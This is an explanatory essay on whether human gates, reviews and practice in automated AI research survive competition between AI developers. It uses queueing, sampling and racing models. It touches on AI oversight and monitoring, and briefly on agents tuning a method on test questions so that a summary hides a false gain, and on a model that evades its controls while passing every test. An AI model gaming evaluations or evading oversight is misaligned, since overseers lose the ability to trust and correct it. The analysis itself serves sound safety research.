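# Human judgment in automated AI research under competition between developers

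## Human judgment steps in automated AI research, and what it would mean for them to survive

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now give much of this work to agents, which are AI programs that can plan a task, write and run code, read the results and continue for hours without further instructions. People still take part, mainly by choosing the questions, approving work and judging results. Agents could otherwise keep working during the hours these steps take, so a company racing against others has a reason to shorten or drop them. Whether the steps can survive that pressure depends partly on how companies behave and partly on what should count as survival.

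### One project, from question to scale-up

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study in which Claude agents ran an open-ended safety research project from end to end. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people who may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the outline. The task has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the distance between them that it recovers:

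recovered share = (method's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For instance, if the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that reaches 70 recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and tested hypotheses, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. Anthropic's staff chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

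A project like this ends in a decision about whether to use the method on a real model. The 97% was of limited help with that decision because the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Somebody has to work out why it fell short and whether a large training run is worth the risk. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a research nonprofit's attempt to list every task in AI research, counts the choice of whether to scale up a training recipe among the tasks that need "taste". It breaks such tasks down finely because people disagree about them.

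Epoch AI sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In the Anthropic study, people handled the decide phase, and agents handled design, build and run. OpenAI describes a similar division between its own researchers and agents. The agents write research code, troubleshoot infrastructure and monitor training runs, and only a minimal fraction of their output is high-level planning. OpenAI writes that its people still set priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. People could keep making these decisions without fully understanding what they are deciding on.

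People could have done more than choose the question at several points in the Anthropic project. Before the agents used any computing power, a researcher could have read their hypotheses and removed those that only exploited the rubric. Someone could also have written one of the training scripts by hand, and rerun the best experiment to check the 97% independently. Before anyone tried the method at scale, a person could have held it back until somebody explained why it transferred poorly.

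### Gates, practice and review

Holding the method back is an example of a *human gate*, which is a point where work stops until a person has decided whether it goes on. Watching a dashboard while the agents keep working is only monitoring, because the work doesn't wait for a decision. Reading their report a week after the large run has started is too late to decide whether to start it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that putting a gate in front of every action is impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points instead, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also lets developers relax approvals as agents prove reliable, so a fall in the number of gates doesn't prove neglect.

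*Deliberate practice* means doing research tasks without AI to keep the skill needed to judge AI's work. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon writing a training script that an agent could write in minutes. The script itself is worth little, but the company keeps a researcher who can tell a sound script from a broken one. The practice is meant to prevent a loss described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). As researchers do less hands-on work, they may lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to identify errors.

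*Substantive review* is review in which a person understands the work well enough to find a fault or reject it. Researchers who study oversight disagree about much of what it should include, but according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) they agree that spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part. It is harder to say how much understanding is enough, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an unusually exact standard. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, and those people would answer without AI generating the replies. Between them, the team would have to show a thorough grasp of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings. They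 would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. This is roughly what one would have expected of a good research team before agents existed, applied to a much larger volume of work.

*Rubber-stamping* is formal approval without independent judgment, the opposite of substantive review. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that a person can satisfy a rule that asks only for approval or rejection without understanding anything about an agent's output. Its example is a coding agent that asks its user to allow a command whose consequences the user cannot realistically assess in the time available. Such a request is "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) attributes rubber-stamping to fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, and notes that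 attention drifts when people supervise a highly reliable system for a long time. More reliable agents may therefore make substantive review harder to sustain.

A *judgment-preserving workflow* is a research process designed so that people still understand the work and decide on it themselves. Its parts depend on one another. If the person staffing an approval gate cannot follow the work, the gate adds only a delay and a formal sign-off. A careful review held after a large run has finished can explain what went wrong but not prevent it. Without practice, reviewers gradually lose the ability both to staff the gates and to review the work carefully.

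### The automation levels

Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each research task on a scale from 0 to 5. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to Anthropic's own research and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. Anthropic's example of AL4, which Lü Qian (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, is a data pipeline that breaks down overnight. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and says "fix it". Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The same breakdown can also illustrate the other levels.

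| Level | Division of work | The broken pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part | An engineer reads the logs and repairs the code alone |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy, for lookups or polishing | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; the person drives and reviews everything | AI drafts a corrected function; the engineer finds the cause and checks every line |
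| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer tells an agent which stage to rewrite, then reassembles the pipeline |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer says "fix it" and approves the result |
| AL5, autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the failure and repairs it, and nobody looks |

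Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and worked fully autonomously on none of it. The ratings are imprecise. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective", and Lü Qian notes that Anthropic concedes the same about the line between AL3 and AL4.

The scale measures how labour is divided between people and AI, not how well people understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the AL4 definition requires a person to approve outputs but not to understand them, so an engineer who reads the repaired pipeline line by line and one who glances at a row of passed tests are both working at AL4. A company's move from AL3 to AL4 therefore doesn't show how closely its engineers review what they approve.

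Because the scale rates each task separately, developers can also place human gates between tasks. For example, a developer could let agents reach AL5 in building and running experiments but still require a person's decision before every scale-up. By definition, that gate disappears only when the scale-up decision itself reaches AL5.

### Three meanings of survival

A human judgment step survives *on paper* if written policy still requires it, *in practice* if people still carry it out, and *in effect* if it still leads people to stop or correct some work that would otherwise have gone ahead.

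Suppose a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which risks trigger which safeguards, requires a senior researcher to approve every training recipe before a large run. AI agents deliver forty recipes a week, each with a summary and a recommendation. The researcher reads the summaries and signs all forty, including one in which the agents tuned the method on the same questions later used to test it. The measured improvement in that recipe isn't real, but the summary doesn't mention the problem. An inspector would find the rule in the policy and forty signatures a week in the log. At ten minutes a recipe, the step takes nearly seven hours of the researcher's week, yet the company would have trained the same models without it.

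People can easily mistake such arrangements for safeguards. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, criticises much of the field for assuming that a human anywhere in the loop turns an automated claim into a verified one. It adds that handing over only the finished output cannot expose the internal failures most likely to matter. The researcher with forty summaries receives only finished output.

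We cannot tell from the log whether the step works. A reviewer who approved all forty recipes in a week may have barely read them, or may have checked them carefully in a week when all were sound. A *seeded-flaw test*, in which somebody plants known faults in the work and counts how many the reviewers catch, can distinguish the two cases. A researcher who catches eight out of ten planted faults is doing substantive review, even in a month with no real rejections. The test does not measure whether people prepare better work because they expect questions, an effect Bodkin and colleagues hope their audits will have.

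Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish oversight capacity, the ability to understand and control the research, from the oversight a company actually achieves. A developer may employ people who could judge all forty recipes properly and still skip the judging because of its cost or through negligence. Deliberate practice protects the capacity but does not make anyone use it.

A step may also disappear for a good reason. Chan and colleagues list several ways automation could make oversight easier: agents leave extensive logs, AI tools may check work better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. If the developer in the example removed its gate after seeded-flaw tests showed that an automated checker caught everything the researcher caught, the step would be gone in all three senses. Research might be no less safe, at least until the checker failed and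 the company needed someone who still knew how to read a recipe. There is no such evidence when approval weakens under pressure and nobody has measured what it was catching.

### What could keep a step in place

A company might keep a human step out of its own interest, because of norms or commitments it shares with other companies, or because the law requires it. The comprehension audit illustrates the differences. Bodkin and colleagues allow an internal team, an accrediting organisation or a regulator to supervise the auditors, and the researchers would be asked the same questions in each case. With an internal team, the executives who want the release can also end the audits, and outsiders may never hear of it. If the company has made a voluntary public commitment that is not legally binding, it can still withdraw, but doing so would do some damage to its reputation if anyone notices.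 Under a regulator, withdrawal is an offence, which helps to the extent that the regulator can see inside the company.

Bodkin and colleagues note that flaws in research code can pass into a trained model, where the developer may not detect them and can remove them only by expensive retraining. A company that wants a good model therefore has its own reasons to catch such flaws early.

A company that keeps human review bears all of the delay but gets only part of the benefit. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. Review helps the company avoid retraining, but it also protects the public and the company's rivals, since both can be harmed if a missed fault leads to a model that evades its controls. Rivals, including any that have cut their own reviewers, also benefit when the company has people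 who can still step in if automated research goes wrong, but nobody pays the company for this protection.

Some simple arithmetic shows where competition enters. Let *H* be the expected harm that a step prevents and *s* the share of it that would fall on the company itself. Let *d* be the plain cost of the delay, and *r* the cost in competitive position, meaning the lead the company gives up over careful rivals or the ground it loses to careless ones. Left to itself, the company keeps the step only if

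*sH* > *d* + *r*

Suppose *H* is 30, *s* is one fifth and *d* is 4. Without rivals, *r* is zero and the company keeps the step, because it would lose 4 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it. Now add two rivals in the same position and let *r* be 5. The company would lose 9 by keeping the step and still only 6 by dropping it, so it drops the step, and so do the others. Each company saves 4 but bears 6 from each of the three omitted steps, 18 in all, and the public bears another 12 per step. All three companies would do better if they all kept their steps, but each would still gain by quietly dropping its own.

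With these numbers, a commitment holds if the trust a company would lose by breaking it is worth more than 3, and a law holds if the expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 3. Either could also work by reducing *r*, if companies could verify that their rivals were keeping the same steps.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about a much larger step, a pause in development. It writes that a pause by one company alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A leading developer has some interest in believing that its own restraint would be futile. A gate before scale-up also slows a developer far less than a pause, and the argument weakens as *d* and *r* shrink. Of the two, *d* is easier to estimate because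 it depends mostly on how much of a project's time the human steps take.

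## How much speed human steps cost

A human decision may take only a few hours, but those hours matter more as the work around them gets faster. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl observed that speeding up one part of a processor's work helps less and less as the remaining part comes to take up most of the time. Amdahl's law also applies to AI R&D automation, where the agents' work speeds up and people's decisions mostly do not.

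### One project with and without its gates

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours when people do all of it. Ten of those hours go to human gates: two for reading the hypotheses before anyone tests them, five for checking code and results, and three for deciding whether to scale up. If agents do the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster, their part takes 4.5 hours and the whole project takes 14.5.

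In general, let *g* be the hours spent at gates, *a* the hours of work that agents take over, and *k* the factor by which they speed it up. The project used to take *g* + *a* hours and now takes *g* + *a*/*k*, so

speed-up = (*g* + *a*) / (*g* + *a*/*k*)

The speed-up here is 100/14.5, or about 6.9. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, *a*/*k* would be zero and the speed-up would be only 100/10, or 10. With the agents, the gates' share of the project time rises from 10% to 69%. Dropping the gates would then cut the project from 14.5 hours to 4.5, a further 3.2-fold speed-up. Without the agents, dropping them would cut it only from 100 hours to 90.

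Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that each further step towards full automation yields a greater speed-up than the one before. Keeping people involved therefore means giving up more and more speed as automation advances.

Computing time weakens this argument considerably. Experiments have to run on chips, and a faster agent does not make the chips faster. If the project also needs 30 hours of unavoidable computing, it takes 44.5 hours with the gates and 34.5 without them, and dropping them gains only 1.29-fold. Writing *c* for the computing hours,

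gain from dropping the gates = 1 + *g* / (*c* + *a*/*k*)

| Agents' speed-up on their 90 hours | Gain from dropping gates, no computing time | Gain from dropping gates, 30 hours of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 1.11-fold | 1.08-fold |
| 5 | 1.56-fold | 1.21-fold |
| 20 | 3.22-fold | 1.29-fold |
| 100 | 12.1-fold | 1.32-fold |

In the middle column, the gain grows without limit as agents improve. In the right-hand column, it can never exceed a factor of 1.33, because faster agents don't shorten the remaining 30 hours. If the project ends in a training run that takes a month, or 720 hours, dropping the gates gains only 1.4%. Ten hours of human judgment therefore slow an experiment that runs in minutes by a large factor, but add very little to the time a large training run takes.

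The calculation assumes the steps happen one after another, which overstates the delay in some projects. A reviewer can read the plan for the next experiment while the current one is still running. Agents waiting at one gate can also work on something else, in which case the project finishes later but the company's total output falls by less. The delay is greater when each experiment builds on the last, because the gate then holds up every round. A ten-hour gate adds 100 hours over ten rounds, and there may be no way to reorder the work to avoid this.

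### Reviewers with a queue

The ten hours above count only the review itself. A project may also have to wait for a free reviewer, and the wait can be much longer than the review.

Suppose one reviewer can handle ten items a day on average. In the standard single-server model of a queue, items arrive at random moments, reviews vary randomly in length, and the reviewer takes items in order of arrival. Let λ be the number of items arriving per day, μ the number the reviewer can handle per day, and *W* the average time an item spends in the system, both waiting and under review. The average number of items in the system equals the arrival rate times the average stay, λ*W*, a result known as Little's law. A new item therefore finds λ*W* items ahead of it on average. Each of them needs 1/μ of a day, and so does the new item. (The model's assumption about review lengths implies that an item already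 under review needs, on average, as much further time as a fresh one.) This gives

*W* = (λ*W* + 1) / μ, and therefore *W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle ten items a day (μ = 10), an item spends 0.2 days in the system when five items arrive a day, one day when nine arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive. The review itself takes a tenth of a day in each case. Nearly all of the ten days is waiting, because a reviewer with almost no spare time is slow to catch up after a busy morning.

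The delay depends more on the reviewer's spare capacity than on the length of a review. At five items a day, the reviewer has nothing to review half the time. This slack keeps the queue short, though it may look wasteful to a manager. Doubling the agents' output would use up that slack.

Deliberate practice uses the same spare capacity. A reviewer who spends one afternoon a week on research without AI gives up about a tenth of the working week, so capacity falls from ten items a day to nine. With five arrivals a day, the average time an item spends waiting and being reviewed rises from 0.2 days to 0.25. With nine arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing.

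The formula also helps explain why rubber-stamping is tempting. If 9.9 items arrive a day and the reviewer spends half as long on each, capacity doubles to 20 items a day and the average stay falls from ten days to a tenth of a day. Adding an equally careful second reviewer to the same queue would cut it to about 0.13 days. But a second reviewer needs a salary and months of learning, whereas the first can start skimming immediately.

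These are all long-run averages under simple assumptions. A queue that starts empty would take years to build up to the ten-day average, and agents' output rarely stays constant for that long. Real reviewers also deal with urgent items first and get help when they fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues give an example from safety monitoring at Anthropic, where automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them after further automated filtering. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks, though 50 a week may not be the most people could review. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but consider it unclear whether they could speed up enough.

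### Checking a sample instead of everything

A company can avoid most of the queue by reviewing only a random sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail a review, each random pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being sound, and the chance that *n* picks are all sound is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *d* of finding at least one failure is whatever remains:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and therefore *n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

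Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation for their comprehension audits. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of finding a failure, *n* is ln(0.01)/ln(0.75), or 16.01. Sixteen audits give slightly less than a 99% chance, so the company needs 17.

The formula does not include the number of contributions, so 17 audits work as well for 500 contributions as for 50,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Sampling is therefore one of the few forms of human checking that don't have to grow with the agents' output.

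Bodkin and colleagues also estimate the hours for a pilot of 22 audits. Four staff members would attend each ninety-minute meeting, for a total of 132 hours, and follow-up would bring the staff total to about 150. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours. At the same rate, 17 audits a quarter would take about 770 hours of auditors' time and about 115 hours of staff time, which is less than 25% of one full-time employee's hours in that period.

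The developer described earlier, whose agents deliver forty training recipes a week, produces 520 a quarter. Auditing them all would take 3,120 staff hours in meetings and about 23,600 auditor hours, which is full-time work for some 45 auditors. A company in a race seems unlikely to do this voluntarily, and nobody has proposed it.

Auditing a sample gives less protection, though. If a quarter of the 520 recipes would fail, the 17 audits would find about four of the 130 bad ones. The other 126 would go ahead unless the findings led the company to check more of them. So a sample can reveal that researchers are losing their understanding of the work, but it cannot replace a required review before a particular risky decision.

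Rarer failures also take many more audits to detect. For a 99% chance of detection, a 5% failure rate requires 90 audits and a 1% rate requires 459. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits by signs of risk when failures are uncommon. If auditors recognise only half of the failures they examine, a 25% failure rate is as hard to detect as a 12.5% rate would be with perfect auditors, and the required number of audits rises from 17 to 35. Seventeen is a minimum because it assumes random selection, independent failures and auditors who never overlook a failure.

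### What holds agents up in practice

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. The study also found that waiting for a person's input made up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, Fortune reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

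By Amdahl's law, the 80% figure would mean that removing every wait could make a session five times faster. But it does not measure how much human gates slow work down, because it does not separate time an employee spends studying an agent's results from time when the agent has finished and the employee is in a meeting. An employee who runs several agents at once will also leave some of them waiting, even without approval rules, because agents need instructions. Hochstein (2026) points out in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle session may do the company little harm.

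Hochstein reports in the same study that, at 250 words a minute, a person in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. For finance and accounting, the figure is 43 hours, just over a normal working week. Much of that text may not need a reader, but researchers at Anthropic can read only a fraction of what their agents produce, so somebody has to decide which parts to read.

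Agents also wait when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which a managing agent directed others in building 11 features of a phone app. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6-hour run. The rest went to test runs, software builds, checks in a phone simulator and similar categories. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Building one developer's app is very different from frontier research, and Blahunka expects that the analysis put about 10% of the time in the wrong category. Still, the example shows that slow reviewers don't cause all of an agent's idle time, and that engineers can reduce some of it without changing human review.

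Faster research labour also does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organisation about an Anthropic model, offers a rough formula. If everyone at a company worked *x* times faster with the same computing power, AI R&D would go about *x*^0.55 times faster. The post attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and one third to larger training runs, which faster labour does not directly enlarge. Overall progress would then speed up by

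(2/3) × *x*^0.55 + 1/3

If labour becomes four times faster, research becomes about 2.15 times faster and overall progress about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires labour to be about 5.3 times faster. If dropping the gates made all of a company's research labour 3.2 times faster, as in the project without computing time, overall progress would be about 1.6 times faster.

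These numbers rest on one researcher's judgment about the exponent. The post also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the 1.6 to 1.3 or 1.8. The worked project treated the 30 hours of computing as a fixed minimum, but the formula assumes that people who think faster can always get somewhat more out of the same chips, for example by designing better experiments. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate at very high speeds, and the post limits its formula to increases of less than about thirtyfold.

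Researchers who have worked at leading companies tend to regard computing power as the main limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five of them were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress perhaps 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time experiments take to run as the primary constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The interviewers recruited all five through their own networks, and the researchers stressed how uncertain their guesses were.

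Earlier interviews gave a similar but less definite result. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI and concluded that it was unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster projects, partly because of limits on computing. The report's forecasts have proved inaccurate. The two most optimistic participants thought that agents might write and run experiments from a plain description within five years, and agents were doing so within two. The point about computing has held up better. Pistillo and colleagues still call computing a "clear gating factor" in late 2026, although they expect competition to push companies into removing the human steps anyway.

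People and computing power are probably the main bottlenecks in different kinds of work. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time accounts for most of the cost of small experiments, while large ones depend on computing power. If so, agents make people the bottleneck mainly in small, quick studies. Computing power would limit large runs whether or not a person had to approve them first.

### When a gate saves time

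A gate can also make research faster by stopping faulty or pointless work before it uses up more time. Some of Forethought's interviewees thought such waste was substantial. One used "bug" broadly to include experiments that work perfectly but answer a misguided question, and thought that avoiding every subtle bug of this kind would make research significantly more efficient. Others expected smaller gains. Researchers usually try large experiments at small scale first, which removes most coding errors, and one interviewee thought many people are already good at choosing experiments.

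Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work is faulty, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, and *L* the hours the company saves when a fault is caught at the gate and not later. A gate that takes *g* hours then saves time on average if

*pqL* > *g*

Time spent waiting in the queue also counts toward *g* if it holds up the project. If the ten hours in the worked project are a single gate before everything else, and any fault that gets past it forces the company to repeat all the work that follows, then the share of projects in which the reviewer must catch a real fault, *pq*, is at least *g*/*L*.

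| Work that follows the ten-hour gate | Hours saved by catching a fault | Share of projects in which the gate must catch one |
|---|---|---|
| People do it all | 90 | 11% |
| Agents do it, no computing time | 4.5 | Over 100%, so it never pays |
| Agents do it, with 30 hours of computing | 34.5 | 29% |
| Agents do it, with a 720-hour run | 724.5 | 1.4% |

When a whole project takes agents 4.5 hours, letting them fail and try again is quicker than a ten-hour review, even if they fail most of the time. Before a month-long run, the same review saves time if the reviewer catches eight faults in ten and at least about one proposal in 58 is faulty. It therefore makes sense for a company that wants only speed to drop human review of small experiments and keep it before scale-up.

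A shortage of chips strengthens the case for that gate. Suppose a company can do 100 runs a month, agents propose more than that, and a fifth of the proposals are faulty. Without the gate, 80 runs are useful. If reviewers catch four fifths of the faulty proposals and other proposals take their places, about 95 runs are useful, a gain of 19%. The reviewers have to read about 119 proposals a month, but the chips never stand idle as long as there are always approved proposals in reserve. Human review then increases the number of useful runs, although each proposal takes longer to go from idea to result.

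The gain depends heavily on *q*. If a reviewer approves everything, *q* is zero and the gate only adds delay. Outsiders do not know *q* at any frontier developer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have begun to plant failures in agents' records to test their automated monitors, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

Two other factors make human review harder to justify. Reviewers sometimes reject sound work, and the hours lost that way belong on the same side of the comparison as *g*. An automated checker may also catch many of the same faults in minutes, so where a company already uses one, *q* should count only the faults that a person finds and the checker misses.

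A gate that passes its break-even point causes no net delay, so *d* and *r* in the earlier arithmetic, the costs of delay and of lost competitive position, are both zero, and the company has reason to keep the gate whatever its rivals do. Competition threatens the gates that take more time than they save. Some of these guard against faults that would never slow the company down. A model that has learned to evade its controls might train on schedule and do well on every test, in which case *L* is zero even if the eventual harm to everyone else is enormous.

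## What models of racing predict

A company may keep a gate that takes more time than it saves if it fears an accident or expects its rivals to keep theirs. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can show when those reasons are strong enough for the company to keep the gate. Researchers have applied it to AI races since at least 2013. Most of their models represent safety as a single quantity that each company chooses, so they apply to human gates only to the extent that gates trade speed for safety.

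### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep their gates, or both drop them, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one drops its gates, it works faster and wins 70% of the time. Each company that drops its gates also adds a 5% chance of a serious accident, which costs each company *L*, whoever caused it.

If *L* is 200, each company that drops its gates lowers both companies' expected payoffs by 10. If only one does so, it expects 70 − 10 = 60, and its careful rival expects 30 − 10 = 20. If both do, each expects 50 − 20 = 30.

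| Payoff to company A | B keeps its gates | B drops its gates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its gates | 50 | 20 |
| A drops its gates | 60 | 30 |

A and B each gain 10 by dropping their gates, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them, and each ends up with 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Dropping the gates raises a company's expected prize by 20 and its expected accident loss by 0.05*L*, so both companies keep their gates without any agreement or law if *L* is above 400. But each company would then have to expect an accident to cost it more than four times the prize, and a company cannot lose more than it has. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper they wrote while at OpenAI, point out that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic risks if their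 ability to pay caps their losses.

The threshold falls if the gates also catch wasted effort. Suppose they catch so much that if only one company drops its gates, it wins just 55% of the time. That company then gains 5 by dropping them, and both companies keep their gates once *L* exceeds 100.

Harm to outsiders has the opposite effect. If the two companies split the whole cost of an accident, they keep their gates once the total exceeds 800. If outsiders bear 90% of it, each company bears only 5%, and the companies keep their gates only once the total exceeds 8,000. If an accident costs 4,000 in all, each company's share is 200, so the payoffs are those in the table and both companies drop their gates. The 10% chance of an accident then costs outsiders 360 on average, more than three times the prize.

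### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

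A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. The team's *enmity*, *e*, ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is small, the teams are so close in skill that one can overtake almost any other by giving up a little safety.

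When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* in either case. The gain is therefore ε*se*/*μ*. The team also has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the lower safety makes a disaster more likely, so the loss is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

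*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. More enmity and more teams both lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
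|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely down the table and to the right, but adding teams does not always increase the danger. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

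The model's most surprising result is that risk is usually higher when teams can see each other's capabilities, which matters for proposals to make companies disclose how they do research. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead, while one that sees it is far ahead can take full precautions. The first effect usually outweighs the second because, in the model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the same set-up, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They find that making everyone's capabilities public is then less risky than keeping them private, unless small leads are highly decisive. Their model is about states racing for a military technology, but luck also plays a part in AI research. Neither model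 covers the disclosure of safety measures, such as gates.

### When a rule helps

A rule that forces every company to keep its gates slows them all down, so it helps only if the added safety is worth more than the lost speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out when this is true. In their model, developers need many steps to reach a final prize and earn a smaller benefit at each step. Those who ignore safety procedures go faster by a factor *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

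When the goal is near, the final prize dwarfs everything else, and it is enough to compare payoffs per unit of time. Two careful developers get half the prize each. Two reckless ones also split it, but they get it *v* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets *v*(1 − *p*)/2. Careful conduct is better for both if 1/2 exceeds this amount, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

The developers may not choose it, however. A reckless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize and gets *v*(1 − *p*), while the careful one gets nothing. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever conduct is doing better. Careful conduct spreads if it earns more against an even mix of careful and reckless rivals, which works out to

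*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If recklessness makes development 1.5 times faster, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take care without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they all took care, but they become reckless without a rule, so a rule helps. Below 33%, a rule slows development by more than the added safety is worth. Han and colleagues call this last range the innovation zone, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. That harm could make a rule worthwhile there too.

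The worked project with ten hours of gates gives two very different values of *v*. Dropping the gates makes a small study with no computing time about 3.2 times faster, and the range in which a rule helps runs from 69% to 90%. Dropping them before a month-long training run increases speed by only 1.4%, and the range runs from 1.4% to 67%. The model predicts that developers will drop even a gate that barely slows them unless the risk is enormous, because whoever finishes first in the model, even by an hour, wins the entire prize. A ten-hour delay in a month is unlikely to decide who leads the AI industry, so the two-company game is a better guide to gates before large runs, since a smaller gain in speed could mean a smaller gain in the odds.

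When the goal is far away, income along the way matters more than the final prize. Reckless conduct then becomes rare if either the risk of a setback or the chance of being found out is high enough. In some of these cases, Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk-taking would improve welfare.

### Why better safety tools may not save the gates

Better tools, such as automated checkers that find faults in minutes, may not let companies escape the trade-off. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which each company chooses a point on a curve between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so the company could have more safety at the same performance. It could also use some of the improvement to take more risk and gain performance, as drivers may drive faster once they have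 seatbelts, which economists call risk compensation. Competition strengthens this effect, and in some cases it cancels the whole benefit.

Suppose a company starts using a checker that catches half of the faults its reviewers catch. It could keep the reviewers and let fewer faults through. Or it could drop the reviewers, work faster and let more faults through, while describing the checker as a safety improvement.

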